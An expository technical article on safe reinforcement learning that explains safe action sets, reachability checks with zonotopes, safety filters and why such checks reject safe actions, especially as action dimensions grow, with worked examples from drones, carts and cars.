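# Learning which actions are safe for reinforcement learning agents with many action dimensions

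## What a safe action set is

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program, the agent, observes the state of a system, chooses an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total. A drone or robot arm that learns this way can break itself or hurt someone, so engineers often restrict such an agent to actions that some procedure has checked beforehand. The safe action set of a state is the set of all actions that are actually safe in that state. Engineers can seldom specify this set exactly, so they work with an estimate, whose quality determines how safe the agent is and how much it can do.

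In a small benchmark from *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues trained agents to hold a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, steady in a vertical plane. The state is a list of six numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt angle and the rate of change of tilt. The action is a vector of two numbers, one for thrust and one for tilt. Each coordinate is an action dimension, and all the vectors the agent may issue form the action space, which is a rectangle here. A humanoid robot may have 29 action dimensions. The reward is close to 1 when the drone hovers at its target and falls exponentially as the state moves away from it. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability distribution over actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. Random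 accelerations disturb the drone throughout. Without a safeguard, the standard algorithms in this test kept violating the safety limits even after their training had converged.

### Harmless now and still unsafe

An action can break no rule when the agent takes it and still make an accident certain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no brake will stop it in time.

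*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) derives a formula for the boundary when a robot moves along a line toward a wall. If the robot moves at speed $v$ and can brake at no more than $\bar u$, it needs a distance of $v^2/(2\bar u)$ to stop. Any state closer to the wall than that is an inevitable collision state.

Suppose the robot is 10 metres from the wall and approaching at 4 metres per second. Every half second it chooses a new acceleration between −1 (full braking) and +1 (full throttle) metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is 8 metres, so it is safe for now. After half a second of full throttle, it is 7.9 metres from the wall but moving at 4.5 metres per second, and it needs 10.1 metres to stop. If it coasts instead, with an acceleration of 0, it is exactly 8 metres away and still moving at 4 metres per second,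 so it has just enough room to stop. The safe action set in the starting state is therefore the interval from −1 to 0, half of the action space. After the robot has coasted for half a second, its only safe action is full braking. If it had started 20 metres away at the same speed, every action would have been safe. The safe action set depends on the state, so a check has to find it again at every step.

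Control theory has names for the sets of states involved. The constraint set $\mathcal{C}$ holds every state that breaks no rule at this instant. A control-invariant set is a subset $\mathcal{S}$ of it with the property that, from each of its states, some available action keeps the system inside $\mathcal{S}$. The largest such subset, $\mathcal{S}^*$, goes by the name of maximal safe set or viability kernel, and its members are the safe states. Hence

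$$\mathcal{S} \subseteq \mathcal{S}^* \subseteq \mathcal{C}.$$

For the robot and the wall, $\mathcal{C}$ contains every state in front of the wall, and $\mathcal{S}^*$ excludes those where the robot has too little room to brake. When outside forces act on the system, the property must hold under the worst of them. Derajić assumes that the disturbance can react to the controller's choice but not foresee it. This assumption is cautious because a state that is safe under such a disturbance is also safe under one that acts on less information.

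The safe states determine the safe action set. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) include an action in the set only if, after the agent takes it, there is some policy that satisfies the constraints from then on. That policy need not be the one being trained, or be any good at the task.

In practice, people often construct a control-invariant set by picking a small set of states that is obviously control-invariant, such as a vehicle at rest or an aircraft circling in clear air, and a backup policy that leads there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines the recoverable set as all states from which the backup policy reaches that small set within a fixed time without breaking a constraint on the way. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which such a policy took over from a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16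 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The small set at the end makes a short look ahead sufficient. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes states that are "initially feasible", where some policy meets the planner's constraint at the present step, from states that are "endlessly feasible", where such a policy will always exist. A planner that looks two seconds ahead and checks only for collisions in that time can find an acceptable plan now and none a moment later.

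### Reachable sets and zonotopes

In the example with the wall, each action led to one next state. Gusts, slopes and worn gears affect a real machine, so the same action from the same state can lead to different next states. The reachable set is the set of all states the system could be in after a given time, if it takes a given action from a given state, under any disturbance the model allows. An action passes the check if its whole reachable set lies inside a control-invariant set.

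To compute with such sets, a program needs a compact way to store them, and many use zonotopes. A zonotope in $n$ dimensions has a centre $c$ and a number of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$, its generators, and consists of the points

$$c + \beta_1 g_1 + \dots + \beta_p g_p, \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1.$$

One can picture a zonotope as a point stretched along the first generator into a line segment, which is then stretched along the second into a parallelogram, and so on. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a two-dimensional example with centre (2, 4) and generators (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose corners are (1, 2), (1, 4), (3, 4) and (3, 6). If safety requires the second coordinate to exceed the first, subtracting the first from the second gives $2 + \beta_2$. This ranges from 1 to 3, so a single subtraction shows that all of the zonotope's infinitely many points satisfy the requirement.

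The general test works the same way. If the safe region consists of all states $s$ with $Cs \le q$, where $C$ is a matrix and $q$ a vector, then a zonotope whose generators form the columns of a matrix $G$ fits inside exactly when

$$Cc + |CG|\,\mathbf{1} \le q,$$

with absolute values taken entry by entry and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones. The first term places the centre, and the second adds the furthest that the generators can stretch towards each boundary. Krasowski and colleagues use this test to check actions for their quadrotor.

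Two operations build the reachable set: linear maps and sums. Applying a linear map to a zonotope means applying it to the centre and each generator. Summing two zonotopes, which means adding every point of one to every point of the other, adds their centres and combines their generators into one list. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) encloses the next state in a set written as a matrix times the action, plus a zonotope that represents the disturbance and the errors of the linear model. Changing the action therefore moves the reachable set without altering its shape, and the safe actions are those that move it into the permitted region. Repeated sums increase the number of generators, so programs such as the one in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*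 (2026) occasionally replace a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. Because the replacement always encloses the original, it can only make the safety check stricter.

### The safety function and the induction argument

Krasowski and colleagues put the whole procedure into a safety function $\varphi(s, a)$, which returns 1 if the check has verified action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The actions that score 1 form the verified safe action set $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)$. A sound check never returns 1 for an unsafe action, though it may return 0 for a safe one, so the sets nest:

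$$\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_s(s) \subseteq \mathcal{A}.$$

The verified safe action set lies inside the safe action set $\mathcal{A}_s(s)$, which lies inside the action space $\mathcal{A}$.

The set of actions a check verifies can be much smaller than the safe action set, as the robot at 10 metres shows. Suppose the check has to allow for a push towards the wall of up to 0.1 metres per second squared at any moment, a tenth of the robot's maximum braking. Only 0.9 metres per second squared of braking is then guaranteed, and the push may also act throughout the coming half second. The check therefore verifies only accelerations from −1 to about −0.49. If no such push ever occurs, every acceleration from −1 to 0 is safe, and the check has excluded about half of the safe action set.

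In return, the check gives a safety guarantee with no time limit. An action scores 1 only if every state that may follow it breaks no constraint and has at least one verified action of its own. If the agent starts in a state with a verified action and takes one, it therefore breaks no constraint and again has a verified action to take. By induction, the same holds at every step until the episode ends, as long as the agent takes only verified actions. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses the same argument for systems with finitely many states. Its safety controller lists the permitted actions for each state, and every permitted action leads only to states that have a list of their own.

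The safety proof does not involve the policy, so the guarantee holds even for an untrained network that issues random commands, as long as something stops the unverified ones. This makes safe training on a physical machine possible. The guarantee does depend on the abstract model behind the check, which must include everything relevant to safety that the real system can do, a property called conformance. Krasowski and colleagues consider hard guarantees unattainable without such a model. Hobbs and colleagues point out that testing a trajectory at a finite number of instants does not strictly rule out a violation between them. Some specifications for self-driving cars do not count a collision as a violation if another road user caused it and the car could not have avoided it.

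### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A safety check can accept a dangerous action (a false safe error) or reject a safe one (a false unsafe error). *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calls these misses and refusals, and proves that under some conditions avoiding one forces the other. It studies checks that observe the world only through a compressed encoding of a camera image. Two situations with similar encodings may still differ, for instance in where an obstacle stands. The paper groups recorded actions into cells with similar encodings and similar commands, and considers a check that gives one verdict per cell. If a cell holds nine safe actions and one dangerous one, the check can refuse the dangerous one only by refusing all ten. To accept no recorded dangerous action, it must refuse every safe action that shares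 a cell with a dangerous one. A check that can distinguish more situations can refuse fewer safe actions.

A check designed for guarantees tolerates only false unsafe errors, because the induction argument requires a verified action at every step. One false safe error can lead the system into a state with no verified action, and the proof then no longer covers any later step. A false unsafe error leaves the proof intact as long as one verified action remains, but it reduces performance because the robot brakes earlier than necessary or takes a longer route. This loss has no natural limit. A check that rejects every action never makes a false safe error, but it leaves no state in which the agent could start. Even with a less extreme check, Krasowski and colleagues note that an agent confined to one or a few verified actions cannot learn properly, because it has nothing to compare.

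### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

Not every method is meant to prove safety. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) grades methods by how strongly they ensure that a constraint is satisfied. The constraint is written as a function $c$ of the state, the action and the disturbance, and it is satisfied when $c \le 0$.

A soft constraint discourages violations without preventing them. The designer either subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation or requires the expected total of violations over an episode to stay below a threshold. The agent can still try any action, and early in training it will try unsafe ones. The advantage is that the designer needs no explicit model of the system.

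Probabilistic guarantees require $\Pr(c \le 0) \ge p$ for a chosen $p$ below 1. They suit systems whose errors and disturbances cannot be bounded. In the survey's definition, the probability applies to each time step rather than to a whole run. If a robot satisfies its constraint with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without a violation only about 37 per cent of the time.

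Under a hard guarantee, $c \le 0$ holds at every time step for every disturbance the model allows. The verified safe action set and the induction argument apply to this kind of guarantee. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with car collisions or voltage limits in a power grid. These constraints require an accurate model and some tolerance for conservatism, according to the review. It recommends soft constraints for exploration in simulation and for limits that express a preference. It also suggests combining the two, with soft penalties during training and a hard filter on the real machine.

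Three methods prevent the agent from executing an action that fails the check. Action replacement substitutes a verified action, such as full braking or a random draw from the verified set. Action projection executes the verified action closest to the one the agent proposed, so in the push example, a robot that proposes +0.5 would execute −0.49. Action masking lets the agent propose only verified actions.

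## How an abstract model comes to reject safe actions

The abstract model behind a safety check consists of a few equations of motion and a disturbance set that represents everything the equations leave out. Several features of the model and its computations make the check reject actions that would have been safe on the real machine.

### One check, step by step

Suppose a cart runs along a rail, and its position $x$ must stay between −1 and 1. At each step the agent picks an action $a$ between −1 and 1, a disturbance $w$ adds to it, and the next position is

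$$x' = x + a + w.$$

The engineers do not know the exact disturbance, so they assume its size never exceeds 0.3. The positions from −1 to 1 then form a control-invariant set, because the action $-x$ always brings the cart to within 0.3 of the middle.

The cart is at 0.5, and the agent proposes an action of 0.4. The check applies the equation to these two numbers, which gives 0.9. It then adds the disturbance set, which turns this single position into a reachable set from 0.6 to 1.2. Part of the reachable set lies beyond 1, outside the verified safe states, so the check rejects the action, and a filter that uses action projection executes 0.2 instead.

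Suppose the real disturbance never exceeds 0.05. The cart would have stopped between 0.85 and 0.95, so the action was safe. At this position, an action passes if $0.5 + a + d \le 1$, where $d$ is the assumed bound on the disturbance (the left end of the rail is too far away to matter). With the true bound of 0.05, the safe action set is [−1, 0.45]. With the assumed bound of 0.3, the verified safe action set is [−1, 0.2], which is about 83 per cent as long.

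The loss of safe actions depends on the position and grows with the bound. In the middle of the rail, the larger bound cuts off both ends of the set, which shrinks from [−0.95, 0.95] to [−0.7, 0.7], or 74 per cent of its former length. If the engineers assume a bound of 1, the only action that passes at position $x$ is $-x$. Above 1, no action passes at any position, although the real cart is as easy to control as before.

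On a real machine, the check must allow for sensor error, movement between control steps and computation time, and each allowance enlarges the reachable set a little. Because sensors are inexact, the check starts from a set of possible states instead of a single one. To cover movement between control steps, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) encloses all states that the system can pass through during an interval, as well as those it can reach at the end. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection Using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2023) suggests reserving a fixed time for the computation, predicting where the system could be when that time is over, and starting the check from there. If the computation overruns, the machine keeps to its last safe plan or carries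 out a failsafe manoeuvre.

### Why engineers accept an abstract model

The main reason is computing time, since the check has to finish within one or a few control cycles. For the reachability algorithm that Kochdumper and colleagues use, computing time grows with the fifth power of the number of state variables, so doubling the variables multiplies it by about 32. Methods that compute the largest possible safe set on a grid scale far worse, and Krasowski and colleagues consider them infeasible for systems with more than four state variables.

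Krasowski gives another reason, which concerns other road users. A self-driving car needs one model that covers the behaviour of every car it might meet, and engineers have to derive it from a few recorded trajectories. A common choice is a point mass that can accelerate in any direction up to some limit. The point mass can move in ways real cars cannot, such as sliding sideways, so a safety check that uses it errs on the side of caution.

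Conformance allows an abstract model to err only by rejecting safe actions. Engineers establish conformance using recordings of the real system. For a test on a small model racecar, Kochdumper and colleagues recorded drives and computed how large the disturbance set had to be to account for them. The resulting bounds were −0.007 to 0.0035 metres per second squared for the acceleration error and −0.0104 to 0.0132 radians per second for the turning error. They also derived bounds for the measurement errors. The guarantee assumes that later drives stay within the same limits.

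A simpler model needs a larger disturbance set, because the set must cover whatever the equations omit. Suppose the cart's rail is bumpy, and the true equation contains an additional term $0.25\sin(5x)$ and a random disturbance of at most 0.05. The additional term is predictable, because it depends only on the position $x$. An engineer who drops it must raise the disturbance bound to 0.3, and the check then has to allow for a push of that size in either direction at every position. Krasowski notes that in a strongly simplified model, uncertainty from omitted terms is often larger than the system's actual randomness.

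### Where the conservatism comes from

The most obvious reason an abstract model rejects safe actions is that engineers fix its disturbance bound in advance for the worst case. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of such a bound on a small quadrotor flown through an artificial canyon in a laboratory. The canyon narrows along the way, and its walls deflect air from the rotors back at the drone, so the disturbances are strongest deep inside. A fixed bound has to cover that worst case everywhere. Averaged over small squares of floor and five flights, the safety check passed 24.99 per cent of the learning controller's actions in the canyon with a fixed bound, and 63.1 per cent when the system kept adjusting the bound to the disturbances it had just measured.

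Conservatism may not explain all of this gap. The adjusted bound covers three standard deviations around a predicted mean, and the method does not account for events such as someone suddenly pushing the drone, so some of the additional actions it allowed may have been less safe than predicted. Still, the fixed bound's extra rejections disrupted training. Whenever the check rejected an action, a conventional controller took over and the learning controller skipped a training step. This happened many times in a row in the narrow part of the canyon.

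Other agents make the same problem worse, because a driver's behavior can vary in many more ways than a gust of wind can. Krasowski tested a two-part filter for urban driving. The first part covered following and changing lanes. With this part alone, the car reached its goal more often than with no filter but still caused collisions at intersections. The second part prevented these collisions by accounting for everything other cars might do there. It did not account for right-of-way rules, so the car mostly waited until the intersection was certain to be free and reached its goal much less often. On highways, which have no crossing traffic, a similar filter lowered the goal-reaching rate only slightly.

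The reachable set grows with the number of steps checked. If the check on the cart evaluates a fixed sequence of actions, each step adds 0.3 of uncertainty. After four steps the reachable set extends 1.2 in each direction, which is wider than the whole safe region, so no four-step plan can pass. The real cart would measure its position after each step and correct its course, which keeps the uncertainty at 0.3. A check can account for this by including a feedback controller in the model, as Kochdumper and colleagues do for a car with large disturbances.

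The computation adds errors of its own, which also accumulate. Suppose a program can only store rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, and the system turns a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step. After one step the program must enclose the tilted square in an upright box, whose sides are about 1.41 times as long as the square's. The same happens to the box at every later step. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the sides of the box are 16 times as long as those of the original square. Zonotopes avoid this error, because turning a zonotope gives another zonotope. They still grow when a program reduces the number of generators or when the system is nonlinear.

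The simplest set computations require linear equations, so nonlinear systems have to be approximated. For example, a drone that tilts by an angle $\theta$ while its rotors produce thrust equal to its weight accelerates sideways by $g\sin\theta$, where $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. The linear approximation is $g\theta$, which is too large by about 0.04 metres per second squared at 0.3 radians and by about 0.35 at 0.6 radians. To keep the safety guarantee, the engineer can either forbid large tilts, as Hadjiloizou and colleagues do by tightening the limits on states and actions, or add the error to the disturbance set. If one computation covers all tilts up to 0.6 radians, the second option allows for an error of 0.35 on every action, including gentle ones whose true error is almost zero. Kochdumper and colleagues list this among the sources of conservatism in their own method.

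Checks also reject safe actions because they often test only whether one particular backup controller could rescue the system after the proposed action, when the action is safe if any controller could. The robot in the previous section, 10 metres from the wall, has safe accelerations from −1 to 0. If its backup controller never brakes harder than 0.8, perhaps to protect a fragile load, the check verifies only accelerations from −1 to −0.8, a fifth of the safe action set.

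The check that Hadjiloizou and colleagues use is also strict, because it requires that the drone be able to return to the state it was in before the action. This rules out safe actions that cannot be undone within the time considered. Restricting future actions has a similar effect. Kochdumper and colleagues first assume that the agent holds one action for the whole look-ahead, and they warn that in practice this would often leave no acceptable action. Letting the action change once, halfway through, enlarges the set of states the system can reach.

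Finally, many programs require the safe set to have a convenient shape. In one form of action masking, Krasowski and colleagues stretch or shrink the agent's output to fit the verified set, which must be a box with the same centre as the action space. The cart's action space is centred on 0, so for the cart at 0.5, the true safe set of [−1, 0.45] shrinks to [−0.45, 0.45], and the verified set of [−1, 0.2] shrinks to [−0.2, 0.2]. The disturbance bound alone left 83 per cent of the safe actions, but adding the box requirement leaves 28 per cent. With more action dimensions, a box can exclude an even larger share of the safe actions.

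### What a rejected action costs

The share of safe actions that a check rejects does not determine how much reward the agent loses. Suppose the cart at 0.5 earns the most when it moves to 0.6. The best action is 0.1, which passes under either bound, so the larger bound does not reduce the agent's reward. Now suppose the check rejects the same actions, but the reward equals the cart's position and the disturbance averages zero. The agent can aim for 0.95 with the true bound but no further than 0.7 with the assumed bound, so it loses about 26 per cent of its reward at every step.

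*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) proves the general result behind the first case. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An agent that trains and runs with such a filter can achieve the same long-run reward as the best policy that never violates a constraint. It cannot exceed that reward, because the filter executes only safe actions, but it can match it, because every safe action remains available.

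The first half of this argument still holds for a check that rejects some safe actions, but the second half does not. The agent can do only as well as the best policy that uses only verified actions. This policy matches the best safe policy if some optimal safe policy takes only verified actions in every state it visits. Rejecting even one safe action can therefore matter a great deal if the task depends on it, as when a robot has to pass through a doorway and the check rejects the gap as too narrow. Krasowski and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a car's only remaining option may be to stand at the side of the road forever.

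Oh and colleagues also tested filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive quickly around a circle without touching any walls or pillars. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car could then stop. In five training runs per task, the car never hit anything. Its final reward matched that of an unfiltered agent on the first task and exceeded it on the second. This filter relies on a single backup policy and is not perfect in the theorem's sense, but any safe actions it rejected evidently mattered little in these tasks. The theorem covers the final result of training, not how long training takes.

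### A tighter abstract model instead of learning

If a crude abstract model causes the loss, engineers can try to build a better one instead of learning the safe action set from data. Kochdumper and colleagues do this with a method that computes the reachable set for all actions at once and tracks which action leads to which part of it. The method then looks for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.

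An ordinary zonotope cannot do this accurately if the effects of an action are nonlinear, because it only adds up multiples of its generators. The method therefore uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the factors:

$$c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big)\, g_i + \sum_j \beta_j h_j, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_k, \beta_j \le 1.$$

As before, $c$ is the centre, and $g_i$ and $h_j$ are generators. The exponents $E_{ki}$ are whole numbers. The factors $\alpha_k$ encode the action, which the agent chooses. The factors $\beta_j$ represent disturbances and computation errors, which nobody controls, so an action is safe only if the system avoids every obstacle for all values of $\beta_j$.

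The paper illustrates this with a system that has two state variables and two commands, $u_1$ between −1 and 0 and $u_2$ between 0 and 2. The system starts at (0, 0) and holds its commands for one second. Written in terms of the commands, and apart from rounding, the reachable set is

$$x_1 = 4 + 1.7u_1 + u_1^2 u_2 \pm 0.1, \qquad x_2 = 1.7 + u_1 u_2.$$

The system is in danger if $4x_1 + x_2 \ge 14$ and $x_1 + 4x_2 \ge 8$ are both true. The check calculates $x_1$ and $x_2$ without the error of 0.1, then allows for it by requiring either $4x_1 + x_2 < 13.6$ or $x_1 + 4x_2 < 7.9$. The agent proposes the commands (−0.35, 1), which lead to about (3.53, 1.35), where neither condition holds. The closest safe commands, roughly (−0.5, 1.2), lead to (3.45, 1.10), where $x_1 + 4x_2$ is 7.85.

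About 46 per cent of all possible commands pass this check. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent products such as $u_1u_2$, so their nonlinear part becomes additional uncertainty. Only about 10 per cent of the commands then pass, and even (−0.5, 1.2) fails. In this example, the better shape recovers most of the safe actions that the simpler one loses.

The word "either" in the safety condition makes the search harder. An obstacle with several sides can be avoided by staying beyond any one of them, and the program has to decide which. It does so with variables that can only be 0 or 1, which turns the search into a mixed-integer optimisation problem. Such problems can take very long to solve in the worst case. In the preprint, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) give the sizes of the four systems on which they tested the method:

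| System | State variables | Action dimensions | Look-ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model racecar (real) | 5 | 2 | 2 s | Avoided an obstacle that it hit without the filter |
| Car in traffic | 4 | 2 | 0.8 s | Collisions fell from 10 to 0 in 2,000 scenarios |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 2 | 0.5 s | No violations during training |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 10 | 3 | 3 s | Average correction of 1.13 m/s, against 1.22 m/s for an older method |

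In the traffic test, the car reached its goal in 96.25 per cent of scenarios with the filter and 95.35 per cent without it. The filter therefore did not make the car overcautious, even though it considered every movement of the other cars that traffic rules allow. The quadrotor, which moved in a two-dimensional plane, had to follow a path that partly ran through a forbidden area. An agent trained with the filter needed 400,000 training steps and never entered this area, while an agent that was only penalized for entering it needed 2 million and still entered it after training.

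Only the comparison in the last row measures conservatism directly. Both methods filtered the same trained agent in 100 simulated tunnels full of boxes, and both had to intervene in 5,078 of 5,760 steps. The new method changed the agent's speed commands by about 7 per cent less on average. Polynomial zonotopes probably contribute little to this small improvement, because the model of this quadrotor is linear in the commands. The improvement more likely comes from the search, since the older method tries random actions while the new one solves for the closest safe action.

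According to Kochdumper and colleagues, engineers can make all the method's approximation errors as small as they like by shortening the time steps, splitting sets into smaller pieces, adding sets exactly and letting the planned action change more often. All of this takes computing time, and in three of the four tests the program saved some by replacing nonlinear terms with ordinary zonotopes. In the traffic test, merging similar constraints reduced the average solving time from 0.043 to 0.035 seconds, but the car no longer reached its goal in one scenario. The basic method guarantees safety only for the length of the look-ahead. A guarantee without a time limit requires a failsafe planner or a plan that always ends in a safe stop, which can rule out more actions.

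More computing power would not remove the conservatism that comes from the assumptions. The check on the cart already computes the reachable set exactly and still rejects every action between 0.2 and 0.45, so using another shape for the set would not change this. The check can accept these actions only if the engineers lower the disturbance bound, and they need measurements of the real cart to justify that.

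## What changes when there are many action dimensions

When there are many action dimensions, it takes a lot of computation to describe the safe action set and find an action inside it, whereas having many state variables makes the safe states themselves hard to compute. A system can have one difficulty without the other. A quadcopter has 12 state variables but only four action dimensions, one per motor. A platform that six thrusters push along a single rail has six action dimensions but only two state variables, position and velocity.

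### The cost of many state variables

The grid-based approach mentioned in the previous section, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, gives every state $s$ a value $V(s)$. For a system without disturbances, Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, gives the equation as

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the next state and $h(s)$ is a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on, so a positive value means the state is safe. A program divides the state space into cells and applies the equation to all of them until the values stop changing. With 100 cells per variable, four state variables give 100 million cells, six give a trillion, and the quadcopter's 12 give $10^{24}$.

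The action dimensions enter only through the maximum over $a$, which often takes little computation. In the continuous-time version of the method, if the motors' effects on the state add up, the program can choose the best setting for each motor separately, so doubling the number of motors only doubles the work in this step.

Reachability analysis with zonotopes and similar shapes scales much better than the grid method. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation it needs grows polynomially with the number of state variables for most shapes. Unlike the grid method, however, it cannot represent arbitrary non-convex sets.

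The next obstacle is converting the safe region from one description to another. The zonotope test in the first section requires the region as a list of inequalities, $Cs \le q$, with one row for every side, but programs that compute large safe sets produce a centre and generators. A zonotope with $p$ generators in $n$ dimensions can have up to $2\binom{p}{n-1}$ sides. With five generators per state variable, the maximum is 20 sides for two variables, about 285,000 for six and about 685 billion for 12. Krasowski and colleagues did this conversion for their quadrotor with six state variables, but they think it requires too much computation for larger systems and propose methods that work with the generators directly.

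### Searching for a safe action

The simplest way to map a safe action set is to test a grid of actions. With $k$ values per dimension and $N$ dimensions, the grid has $k^N$ cells. A humanoid with 29 action dimensions has 69 trillion combinations even with only three values per dimension (low, middle and high). A program that checked a million of them per second would need more than two years for a single state.

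Random search avoids the grid but fails when safe actions occupy too little of the action space. Suppose each action coordinate controls one motor and lies between −1 and 1, and the squares of all coordinates must add up to at most 1, perhaps because the motors share a battery. The safe actions then form a ball inside a cube. In two dimensions this ball is a disc that fills 79 per cent of its square, but in ten dimensions it fills only 0.25 per cent of the cube, because every additional coordinate adds to the sum. The square of a random coordinate averages 1/3, so the squares of six random coordinates add up to 2 on average, twice the limit.

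The cautious check on the cart in the previous section kept an interval of length 1.2 out of a safe interval of length 1.45, or about 83 per cent. If one agent drives $N$ such carts on separate rails, checking each cart this way keeps about $0.83^N$ of the safe volume.

| Action dimensions | Share of the cube inside the ball | Random draws for a 99% chance of hitting the ball | Share of the safe volume left by the cart check |
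|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 3 | 68% |
| 6 | 8% | 55 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.25% | about 1,850 | 15% |
| 29 | about $10^{-11}$% | about 51 trillion | 0.4% |

Some filters search only near the action the agent proposed. Krasowski and colleagues describe one that draws several random actions near a rejected one and executes the closest one that passes the safety check. If none passes, it executes a failsafe action. This helps when the proposal was almost safe, but it helps less in many dimensions, because a random step goes mostly in irrelevant directions. A random step of length 1 moves about $1/\sqrt{N}$ towards or away from any particular boundary, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.19 in 29.

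These figures apply to blind search. If the safe action set is convex and a program has a formula for it, the program can calculate the closest safe action instead of searching. For the ball, it only has to divide the proposed action by its length, which is as easy in 29 dimensions as in two.

### When actuators depend on each other

In the cart example, each action dimension had its own safe interval, so the safe action set was a box. Most machines have coupling, which means that whether one motor's command is safe depends on what the other motors are doing.

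*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) studies a quadrotor in a vertical plane whose two action dimensions are the thrusts on its left and right sides. The sum of the thrusts moves the drone up or down, and their difference turns it. Suppose each thrust can deviate from its hovering value by up to 1 in either direction, and the drone is safe as long as the two deviations differ by no more than 0.2. The safe action set is a narrow diagonal strip that covers 19 per cent of the action space.

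The largest box that fits inside this strip is a square with sides of 0.2, which contains about 5 per cent of the safe actions. A drone limited to this square can hardly climb, even though raising both thrusts together is safe. A zonotope with generators (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, −0.1) lies along the strip and contains 95 per cent of it. When Stolz and colleagues restricted the set to boxes in their quadrotor test, the program that computes the largest safe action set often found no solution.

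Changing coordinates can remove some of the coupling. In the quadrotor benchmark from the first section, the agent issues a thrust command and a tilt command, and a box works much better for these commands than for two separate thrusts. Krasowski and colleagues suggest finding such coordinates automatically by computing the safe action sets for many states and applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

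### What volume does not measure

As in the previous section, an agent can lose little reward even when many safe actions are rejected. With more action dimensions, this can hold even when nearly all of them are rejected. Suppose the six thrusters on the platform can each push with a force between −1 and 1, and the total force must also stay between −1 and 1. About half of all actions are safe. The largest box inside the safe set limits each thruster to a sixth of its range and contains only about one 24,000th of the safe volume. Yet six thrusters at a sixth of full power still add up to 1, so the platform can move exactly as before, and almost all the safe actions outside the box are just other ways of producing the same forces.

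The cart example leads to a similar conclusion. If the reward is the sum of the carts' positions, the agent loses 26 per cent of its reward whether it drives one cart or 29, while the share of the safe volume that the check permits falls from 83 to 0.4 per cent. The volume would matter for a task that requires an exact setting on every rail at once. If the required settings were spread evenly over the safe intervals, the check would permit only 0.4 per cent of such tasks with 29 carts.

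Stolz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with six action dimensions under a power limit shaped like the ball above. The limit forbids more than 92 per cent of the action space. An agent trained without the limit almost always used forbidden actions but performed only slightly better than the best agent that respected it. The limit is the same in every state and concerns power rather than accidents, so this result may not hold for safe action sets that change from moment to moment.

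The safe share of the action space also does not always shrink as dimensions are added. In the same paper, the safe action set filled on average 70 per cent of the action space for a point that had to avoid an obstacle and 28 per cent for the planar quadrotor, both of which have two action dimensions. It filled 25 per cent for a quadrotor with four.

### Maps of the safe region in two dimensions

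If only a few combinations of variables matter for safety, a safety check may be able to ignore the rest. In an early study of this idea (*Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning*), Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020) compressed the 12 state variables of a simulated quadcopter into two numbers.

The researchers simulated whether a conventional controller could return the drone to a hover from each of 10,000 random states. These states varied in nine variables, so a regular grid of the same size would have had fewer than three values per variable. An algorithm then placed the states on a plane, with states close together if the drone's recovery attempts from them followed similar courses. It moved two states slightly further apart if one attempt succeeded and the other failed. A neural network learned to place new states on the same plane, which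 the researchers divided into 3,600 cells, each with an estimated probability of being safe. The learning agent flies the drone until it enters a cell whose probability is too low, and the conventional controller then takes over.

To imitate the gap between simulation and reality, Zhou and colleagues tested the map on a second simulated drone that weighed 0.8 kilograms instead of 1 and had about a quarter less lift. After 2,000 recovery attempts with this drone, the updated map clearly separated safe states from unsafe ones. A simpler map, which used only the two horizontal velocities, worked almost as well when the drone neither tilted nor spun much. It failed over the full range of states, with many cells near 50 per cent, because a velocity that is harmless in level flight can be fatal when the drone is upside down.

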